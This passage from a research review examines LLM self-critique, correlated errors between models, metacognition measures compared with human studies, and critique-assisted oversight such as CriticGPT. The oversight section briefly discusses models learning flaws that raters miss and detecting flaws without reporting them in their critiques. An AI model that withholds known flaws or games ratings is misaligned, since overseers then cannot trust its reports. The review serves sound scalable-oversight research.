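Starting a new conversation or changing the label on an answer doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, but another model might have that knowledge. Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Among the 21 post-trained models, self-checking produced the smallest gains and checking across families the largest. Post-training reduced Qwen models' gains from checking their own answers but increased their gains from checking answers from other families.

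To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the models' solutions were, using 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the writer's wrong answers the checker accepted. Across families, greater similarity also meant a smaller gain. (Within families, the gains were too small to show a trend.)

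These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of having a model from a different family check the answers. When a strong model such as Qwen3 checks its own answers, the errors are few and subtle. When it checks answers from other families, many come from weaker models such as Llama 3, which make more errors and more obvious ones. Similar solutions may also tend to come from models of similar strength. A fairer test would keep the answers the same and compare the judgments of the model that wrote them with those of an equally strong model from another family.

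*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could find the wrong steps in 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings, produced by the same six models. Two other models marked each step right or wrong, and people reviewed part of their labelling. Four of the six did worse on their own reasoning than on the other models'. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, which were also the best critics overall, with scores of 62.7 and 63.2 (random guessing scored 37.2). Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, which scored 43.2 and 49.7 overall, did better on their own reasoning.

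Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's writing and checking fail in similar ways. But the best models' errors may simply be harder for any critic to find. That can't easily explain every case, since Gemma-4-E4B scored 50.5 overall, almost the same as Gemma-3n-E4B, but did worse on its own reasoning.

### Errors that models share

A second model is useful as a critic only if it catches errors missed by the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

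Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two accurate models that both give the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Some comes from wrong options that are especially tempting, but a checker that chooses the same wrong option as the writer still won't catch the mistake.

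Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a formula that shows how much the choice of a second checker can help. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

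share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ plays much the same part as the correlation between a person's two signals in the second-order model. Some hypothetical checkers show its effect:

| False claims accepted by each checker | ρ | False claims accepted by both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20%, the same checker giving the same verdicts twice | 1 | 20.0% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
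| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| 20% and 20%, independent errors | 0 | 4.0% |

Most of the benefit in this example comes from using a second model at all. After that, choosing a second model that makes half as many errors helps more than reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in the table. They studied 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes that read each model's activations as it processed a true or false claim. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, against 9.8%). With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35, against 0.42), but the share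 was slightly higher (8.9%, against 8.4%). The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

The models in this study judged ready-made claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's writing. Still, the results help explain the earlier finding that a stronger outside checker improved on a majority vote while the small models' own checks did not. The checker's strength probably mattered more than its being a different model.

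Some errors that two checkers share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as both being right. Better checkers contradict themselves less often, so the method may miss a larger proportion of their shared errors.

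Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8.

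## How well people and models know when they are wrong

Comparing models with people requires a score that works for both. Psychologists usually ask people to answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer, and some AI researchers now score language models the same way.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two qualities of confidence ratings. Ratings are well *calibrated* if they match the success rate, so that, for example, 75% of answers rated at 75% confidence are right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

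A perfectly calibrated judge can be useless for finding errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second model is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, which is eight points too high, but flagging every answer rated below 80% would catch all its errors and no correct answers. Anyone who knows how often the second model is right at each confidence level can correct its ratings, but no correction would make the first model's ratings informative, because they are all the same.

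Psychologists call the task *type 1* and the judgement of one's own answer *type 2*. To draw a *type-2 ROC curve*, they move the cut-off through all the confidence scores. At each position they plot the share of right answers above the cut-off (1 − f) against the share of wrong answers above it (1 − h). In the earlier example of ten arithmetic answers, five of the six right answers (83%) and one of the four wrong ones (25%) are above a cut-off of 0.5, which gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve is the AUROC, which is 0.875 in that example.

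### Allowing for skill

People who are better at a task tend to have a higher AUROC, even if they are no better at judging their own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, illustrate this with a person who guesses every answer in a two-choice task. That person is right only by luck, so nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones.

Psychologists therefore measure skill and self-knowledge in the same units. Suppose the task is to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. Skill is then

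d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Somebody who calls 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones positive has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal judge would base confidence on all the evidence behind the choice and on nothing else. If that evidence follows a bell curve and the person has no preference for either answer, the ideal judge's AUROC depends only on skill.

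| Accuracy | d′ | AUROC of an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1 | 0.66 |
| 84% | 2 | 0.80 |
| 93% | 3 | 0.90 |

*Meta-d′* is the d′ an ideal judge would need to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person does. If someone with 84% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.66, their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with 69% accuracy. Their meta-d′ is about 1, and their *M-ratio* (meta-d′ divided by d′) is about 0.5.

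An M-ratio below 1 means that the ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind the choices. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings contain information that the person did not use when choosing, which Fleming and Daw attribute to a second signal. The M-ratio therefore comes close to measuring whether people detect their errors better than they avoid them.

The measure is flawed because it is not completely independent of skill or of a general tendency to be confident. But *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared it with the alternatives and found none that was clearly better.

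### Changing one's mind about what one sees

People can be good at correcting their own quick decisions. Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, had four people decide which of two flickering squares was brighter, in about 5,000 trials each. Participants had 0.8 seconds to choose and could change their answer during the next 1.5 seconds. They changed it in 23.9% of trials, going from wrong to right in 18.5% of all trials and from right to wrong in 5.4%. These changes raised accuracy from 67% to 80%.

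These people corrected 56% of their wrong answers and changed 8% of their right answers to wrong ones. The first rate is 7 times the second, and a ratio of 2 would have been enough to keep their overall accuracy the same.

However, this is not a human version of intrinsic self-correction, because the squares kept flickering after participants chose. They saw new evidence for almost twice as long as they had been allowed before choosing. The short deadline also encouraged errors that a longer look could fix. At least one of the four participants was an author of the study.

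Even with new evidence, the later judgement depended partly on the first. People were less likely to change their minds, and slower when they did, if the first image, shown for about 13 milliseconds, strongly favoured their initial choice.

Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) studied something closer to intrinsic self-correction in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*. Eleven people watched moving dots for 0.8 seconds, then moved a mouse cursor to show which way most of the dots had been going. In about 3% of trials, the cursor set off towards one answer and ended at the other. These changes corrected more errors than they caused in the easier trials, but brought no clear benefit in the harder ones. Most came more than 0.45 seconds after the dots had disappeared, by which time the brain had probably finished processing them.

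The deadline and the method of responding probably account for much of the difference between 24% and 3%, so it does not measure the effect of new evidence. Atiya and colleagues' participants had seen all the dots before they were supposed to respond, so they had less reason to choose hastily, and a change counted only if the person's hand had already started to move. Earlier studies had found similarly low rates of change even though late evidence could affect the decision.

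### Changing answers in examinations

Students reviewing an exam paper also get little new evidence, apart from hints in other questions, but they have much longer to think. *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* cites a 2005 study of medical examinations in which 55% of changes were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 20% from one wrong answer to another. The average improvement was only 1.1%, presumably because candidates changed few answers. In *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations*, a study of veterinary students, most changed some answers, but each changed only a very small proportion.

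Many people expect the opposite, that changing answers tends to lower scores. In *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, 83% of the directors surveyed had heard this claim at some time. In 2005, the psychologists Kruger, Wirtz and Miller called this belief the first instinct fallacy and argued that people remember giving up a right answer more vividly than keeping a wrong one.

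These results cover only the answers that students changed, so they do not show what share of their errors students notice. The students could also leave an answer alone if they felt sure of it, whereas Huang and colleagues told their models to find problems in every answer. Students given that instruction might change more right answers to wrong ones. A fairer comparison would use models that are free to keep their answers, as in *The Calibration Floor*, where the 4B and 9B models also changed very few.

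People do not always correct an error even when someone else points it out. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, participants answered eight questions designed to suggest tempting wrong answers, and got 2.7 right on average. After learning which answers were wrong, they tried again and averaged 3.9, so they corrected 1.2 of their 5.3 errors, or about 23%. This is similar to using an answer key to tell a model which of its answers are wrong.

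### Guessing twice

A second attempt can help people even when they don't know whether the first was wrong. The replication study *Measuring the crowd within again* describes a 2008 experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger for another group, who guessed again three weeks later.

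The explanation is that partly independent errors tend to cancel out. If both guesses have the same error variance, σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two guesses with equal error variance reduces that variance by 20% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and not at all if the correlation is 1. Waiting between guesses may help because people forget their first guess, but it doesn't always. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a 2026 study of face matching, combining a person's repeated decisions raised accuracy, but a delay between them did not significantly increase the gain.

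Another person's guess is usually more independent than one's own second guess. As expected, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* found that asking someone else worked better than asking oneself again. All these experiments are closer to sampling several answers from a model than to self-critique, because nobody has to decide which guess is wrong.

### Do models monitor better than they perform?

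*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, March 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

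The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, all clearly below 1, so none of the models monitored its own answers better than it performed on these tasks.

The experiment gave the models little opportunity to check their answers after choosing them, because each model chose an answer and rated it in the same reply. GPT-5 could reason before replying, but if it noticed a mistake then, it could correct its choice, which would raise d′ as well. Asking for the rating in a separate review would better test whether checking adds information.

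The study also shows that AUROC can be misleading when tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5's M-ratio was about the same on all three tasks, but its AUROC was higher on the tasks it performed better on. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

### Why open questions need another measure

Calculating d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which a question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't provide. Some researchers therefore treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Departures from 1 mostly reflect how widely the confidence scores vary.

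Cacioli had used this ratio in an earlier version of the study, and replaced it with

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen answer is right, and the numerator is how much knowing the confidence score reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if the score removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

The study covers 224,000 answers to factual questions by four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so it comes from the original answering process, without any review. On trivia questions, the score removed between 15% (for Gemma 2) and 30% (for the base version of Llama 3) of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. When Cacioli kept only the highest-scoring half of the answers, Llama's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%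 and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%.

The most striking result in the earlier versions was that less accurate models had more informative confidence. On trivia, ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. But the marking software often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of the answers that human markers accepted from one model and 26% from another. It understated the accuracy of Mistral, supposedly the least accurate model, by 13 percentage points.

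After Cacioli corrected the marking, the rank correlation on trivia weakened from −1 to −0.8, and on a second set of questions it was zero. With only four models, a correlation of −0.8 or stronger would occur by chance one time in six. Some marking errors remain, since 18% of the answers that the improved software still rejected were correct. When the software marks a confident right answer wrong, the model seems not to know when it is wrong, so faulty marking can make a model look worse at both answering and judging its answers.

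*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites M-ratios from an earlier version of Cacioli's study as evidence that training with human feedback may harm self-knowledge in science and technology. The current version of the study no longer uses those ratios.

### Are the unskilled unaware of it?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the means to see that they lack it. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, for example, takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one. Their proposal implies that people need a certain level of skill before self-criticism can work.

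Kruger and Dunning's best-known evidence comes from a test of logical reasoning. The weakest quarter of the participants scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. The strongest quarter slightly underestimated their rank.

Much of the tendency for low scorers to overestimate themselves could arise even if they knew their own ability as well as high scorers do. Test scores depend partly on luck, and many of the lowest scorers were unlucky. Bad luck lowers their scores but not their estimates of their own ability, so they appear to overestimate themselves. People are also generally unsure how they rank and tend to think they are above average, which is a much bigger mistake for someone near the bottom.

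In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) point out that someone who scores close to zero has almost no room to predict a lower score. They asked 665 students to predict their marks in a statistics exam and showed that random errors, together with the limits of the scale, produce the Dunning–Kruger curve. They conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation.

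Their evidence is weaker than that. The version of their model that matches the curve almost perfectly requires random errors that are typically about 30 marks, but the standard deviation of the students' predictions around their marks was 13. With errors of a realistic size, the model fits the weaker students well but the stronger ones less well. According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, defenders of the original explanation also argue that luck in the test scores cannot explain two of Kruger and Dunning's own studies and some later ones.

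In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by measuring meta-d′. They gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles with two possible solutions. To remove the effect of luck, they used 48 puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to measure performance and self-knowledge. After each of those 90, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

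People who did badly had a lower meta-d′, so their ratings were less useful for finding their errors. But their M-ratios were no lower than anyone else's, so they used the evidence they had just as well. They were also less confident than the people who did well. The pattern that Kruger and Dunning had reported came overwhelmingly from differences in performance, not from differences in self-knowledge.

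Kruger and Dunning were therefore right that unskilled people find it harder to spot their mistakes, at least on this task, but probably wrong about why they overestimate themselves. Jansen and colleagues later repeated two of the original studies with 4,000 people, and their modelling also suggests that low performers are less sensitive to evidence about whether they are right. None of these studies found a level of skill at which self-knowledge suddenly appears.

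### Do small models fit the pattern?

If small models resembled the people in Kruger and Dunning's account, they would be bad at recognising what they don't know and would overestimate how much they know. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) provide data on both in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked them whether they knew the answers. In the table, a model flags an answer if it says it doesn't know it. The last column applies the d′ formula, z(h) − z(f), to these verdicts, and guessing gives zero.

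| Model | Answers correctly | Says it knows | Wrong answers flagged (h) | Right answers flagged (f) | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 54% | 50% | 42% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 85% | 77% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 36% | 76% | 52% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 15% | 88% | 83% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% | 19% | 81% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 12% | 3% | 0.68 |
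| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 23% | 5% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 47% | 16% | 0.95 |

The small models are worse at recognising what they know. In the Qwen family this ability improves with size, although the 3B model answered fewer questions correctly than the 1.5B model. Across families, accuracy is a poor guide to this ability, since Llama 3.2 3B was the most accurate of the small models but among the worst at it.

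The models mostly did not overestimate how much they knew. Of the five small models, only the smallest Qwen model claimed to know more answers than it got right, and the other four claimed to know far fewer. Llama got 54% right but claimed to know 15%. GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much more capable, overestimated themselves slightly.

Park and colleagues then trained the small models to report their knowledge better. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and scored every copy on pairs of questions:

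- 2 points for a right answer that the copy said it knew
- 1 point for a right answer that it said it didn't know
- 1 point for a wrong answer that it said it didn't know
- 0 points for a wrong answer that it said it knew.

They moved the model's parameters towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeated the process. A copy could not raise its score by deliberately answering wrongly and admitting ignorance, because a right answer always scored at least as high.

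The training raised the smallest Qwen model's d′ from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell by one point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model lacks self-knowledge because it lacks skill. The largest tenth of the parameter changes produced about three quarters of the improvement, which suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information and needed to learn to report it.

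The model may instead have learned to recognise easy questions. To test this, Park and colleagues taught it invented facts before the training on trivia, then tested its self-knowledge on those facts. Its d′ was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without the self-knowledge training. But the model had studied only half of the questions about the invented facts and answered about half of them correctly, so it may have recognised the ones it had seen.

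After training, the 3B model had a d′ of 1.02, higher than that of any commercial model. The comparison is unfair because type-2 d′ isn't adjusted for skill at the task, and the commercial models had no special training for the test. They also made fewer errors, and those errors were probably harder to recognise. The models judged whether they knew the answers without seeing the ones they gave, so the results are more about predicting errors than finding them.

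### Which comparisons between people and models are fair?

The fairest comparisons give people and models the same questions and ask for the same kind of confidence rating. Steyvers and Peters cite one such study, by Cash and colleagues, in which both tended to be overconfident and could be about equally good at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Liu and colleagues report that some commercial models have judged their confidence better than people, for instance when predicting the results of American football games, but that such experiments often used fewer than 50 questions.

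Forty questions are too few to reveal moderate differences in AUROC. If a model gets 30 of them right, its AUROC depends on how it rates only ten errors, and changing the rating of one error could move the AUROC by as much as 0.1.

Steyvers and Peters describe other similarities between people and models. A person may feel confident because the same answer keeps coming to mind, and researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. Training can also improve the sensitivity of both people and models. These similarities do not show that people and models arrive at their confidence by the same process. McIntosh and colleagues measured people's M-ratios on visual puzzles, while Servajean and Servajean measured models' M-ratios on sentences, so even identical scores would be little help in judging whether people or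 models have better self-knowledge.

Steyvers and Peters suggest that people form a separate evaluation of their answers, while language models may not do so unless asked. Later experiments by Kumaran and colleagues count against the claim about models, at least for Gemma 3 27B. Its activations already contained information about its confidence before the prompt asked for a rating.

According to Liu and colleagues, Cash's team found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after doing a task. Someone who has just failed most of a test can usually tell that it went badly, and may check the next one more carefully. A model that doesn't lower its confidence after a run of mistakes may check its later work no more carefully than if it had done well.

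## What self-critique can support in oversight

A supervisor who relies on self-critique needs a model that recognises its errors and reports them in a form the supervisor can check. This matters most for work that people cannot easily judge alone. Supervising such work, which AI researchers call *scalable oversight*, is a practical problem because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters overlook some kind of flaw, training can reward it, and the model may learn to write answers that look good but contain it.

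The argument for using self-critique has four premises:

1. The model can tell when its output is flawed.
2. It will report the flaw.
3. It can state what the flaw is.
4. A person can check that statement more easily than the work itself.

Whether self-critique helps oversight depends partly on the kind of flaw. Some flaws are honest mistakes, such as a wrong sign in a calculation, which the model would have avoided if it had noticed them. Others the model has a reason not to report, for instance because it has learned to aim for high scores and the flaw produced the score. This need not involve any intention to deceive. Better error detection helps with honest mistakes but does little about the other kind, because the model may already have detected the flaw and left it out of its critique.

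How well models can tell that their work is flawed depends on the task. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its working code from its failing code almost perfectly, while Gemma 3 27B flagged only about a third of its wrong trivia answers. Most of the evidence on the other premises comes from experiments where people read the critiques.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In the founding study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a story's narrator admires a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

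Paid labellers supplied more than 6,000 questions and summaries for training, along with examples of critiques and revisions. One model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary with or without a critique. The knowledge it used to write summaries should therefore also have been available when it critiqued them.

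In the main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by the best model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries, and a person wrote the others, some honestly and some while deliberately hiding a flaw.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
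| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberately hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were things the summary had left out, but labellers also found more serious flaws.

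Labellers who were given critiques reported more flaws, but they could have done so simply by accepting false complaints. The deliberately hidden flaws are a good test of this, because the people who hid them knew what to look for and judged whether the labellers had found them. Critiques helped labellers find more of these flaws too, although they still missed more than half. The experiment may overstate how much a careful reader would gain, since the labellers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. It also doesn't show that a model would reveal a flaw it had hidden itself, since people hid the flaws in this test.

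### Larger models and harder summaries

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability. Because the models had different pre-training data, the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted the labellers' examples after training rather than by parameter count. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that labellers could find, compared with over 30% of the strongest models' summaries. Even among summaries with known flaws, those by stronger models were harder to criticise. The strongest models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than weaker models did, so skill at critiquing had grown faster than the difficulty of the task.

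This result is more encouraging than Song and colleagues' finding that larger models gain about the same number of points from checking themselves as smaller ones. But the summary models had to produce a critique every time, even of a perfect summary, so the result concerns their ability to state a flaw when there is one, and it gives little evidence of how often they would raise false alarms. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks with known answers, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

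Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, whereas the smallest gained little or nothing. The small models did very badly when they had to revise every summary in response to a critique. Even for large models, it was not clear that critiques were worth generating. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques, and choosing the best of eight revisions made without critiques may have worked even better. In this study, critiques more clearly helped the people who read them than the models that wrote them.

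### Flaws that models detect but do not state

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models could put into words everything that they could detect. They compared three measures on the same scale:

- G, the average quality of the model's answers
- D, the quality of the answers when the model's own verdict chooses the better of two
- C, the quality when critiques choose. The model criticises both answers, a person judges how valid and serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

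The difference D − G is a generation-verification gap with two samples. D − C is the drop in performance when the model has to explain its judgement.

Suppose a model is right half the time. Out of 100 pairs of its answers, about 25 will have two right answers, 25 will have two wrong answers, and 50 will have one of each. If the model's verdicts pick the right answer in 40 of those 50 mixed pairs, D is 65%, because the 25 pairs with two right answers also count. If its critiques lead a person to the right answer in only 30 of the mixed pairs, C is 55%. The 10-point gap measures what the model could detect but its critiques didn't convey.

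For summaries, D was higher than C by roughly the same amount at every model size. D was also higher on logic puzzles like those Stav and colleagues used later, but C was higher on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques, and they found no clear sign that this improves with size.

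The conclusion is plausible but not certain, because a verdict can be right without being based on a flaw that anyone could state. For example, a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, and mark down a summary in that style without knowing what is wrong with it. However, the comparison favours critiques in one respect. A person (or software, on the artificial tasks) threw out the invalid ones, so the model could suggest flaws it was unsure about without being penalised for wrong ones. This may be why C was sometimes higher.

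These models learned by imitating human critiques and were not rewarded for getting their summaries approved. The missing critiques are therefore better explained by difficulty in stating flaws than by an incentive to withhold them.

### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

In OpenAI's next major test of the idea, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, so this is close to self-critique but not the same.

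Training a critic is difficult because the people who grade its critiques may not know what is wrong with the code. So McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained one model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

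In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts with "/safedir" would also pass. A programmer can confirm that problem in a minute, even if finding it would have taken much longer.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs without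 training in critique. This rough extrapolation suggests that training a model to criticise can improve bug detection more than a large increase in scale.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and varying how strongly they favoured longer ones when choosing among them, but they did not know which balance was best for training. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the reviews were more thorough than those by contractors alone and contained fewer false complaints than CriticGPT's own.

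Both main test sets contained only faulty code, so they could measure how many false complaints accompany a real bug, but not how often CriticGPT would object to code without bugs. A further test provides some evidence on this. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

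CriticGPT clearly directed people to flaws that others had missed. But in the other 76% of cases the reported problem was false or too minor to matter, so contractors read about four complaints for each important one. The comparison with 6% also combines two effects, since CriticGPT both selected the answers and told contractors what to look for. Some contractors may have accepted a complaint because it sounded convincing.

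### Is judging a critique easier than writing one?

If a critique is too hard to judge, the supervisor might ask for a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one before. For example, a mathematician checking a long proof must look everywhere for errors, whereas one checking a critique of the proof can start with the step it disputes.

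The first test involved 32 graduates, with 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others assessed two of these answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and then gave their own. A third stage used two of these assessments as well as the original answers. Reaching the third stage takes about as much work as answering a question five times, so the table also gives the better result from two votes that took similar effort, one among direct answers and one among second-stage assessments.

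| Subject | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Best vote with similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but voting could achieve most of that increase. Each subject had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 percentage points. Judging critiques beat the best vote by about one question at most in four subjects, and by two or three in maths. A further level, tested in two subjects, beat the best vote by about two questions in each.

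The time participants took is better evidence than their accuracy that the task became easier, since accuracy may have risen because people at later stages saw more of other people's work. In Chinese reading, participants took 17.8 minutes to answer a question and 10.3 minutes to judge two critiques. The average time fell in every subject except maths, where it rose by about a minute.

Wen and colleagues had people judge answers and critiques by two Qwen2.5 models on questions that most participants found too hard. On maths questions, people were right 44% of the time alone, 69% after seeing two answers by the 72B model, and 70% after also seeing its critiques. With another level of critique, their accuracy fell to 66%. The model alone scored between 62% and 64% at each level. People and the model together did better than either alone, but nearly all the benefit to people came from seeing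 the answers.

With the 7B model, people were also most accurate when judging its critiques, in both maths and English, and became less accurate when another level of critique was added. Each fall amounts to only one to three questions and may be chance, but the results don't support the idea that supervisors can keep adding levels. Wen and colleagues also found that the models were poor at higher-level critique. None of these experiments included a critic with a reason to mislead. Two answers to a multiple-choice question also provide a clue that a single long piece of work doesn't, because if they differ, at least one must be wrong.

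### Research reports that left out the flaw

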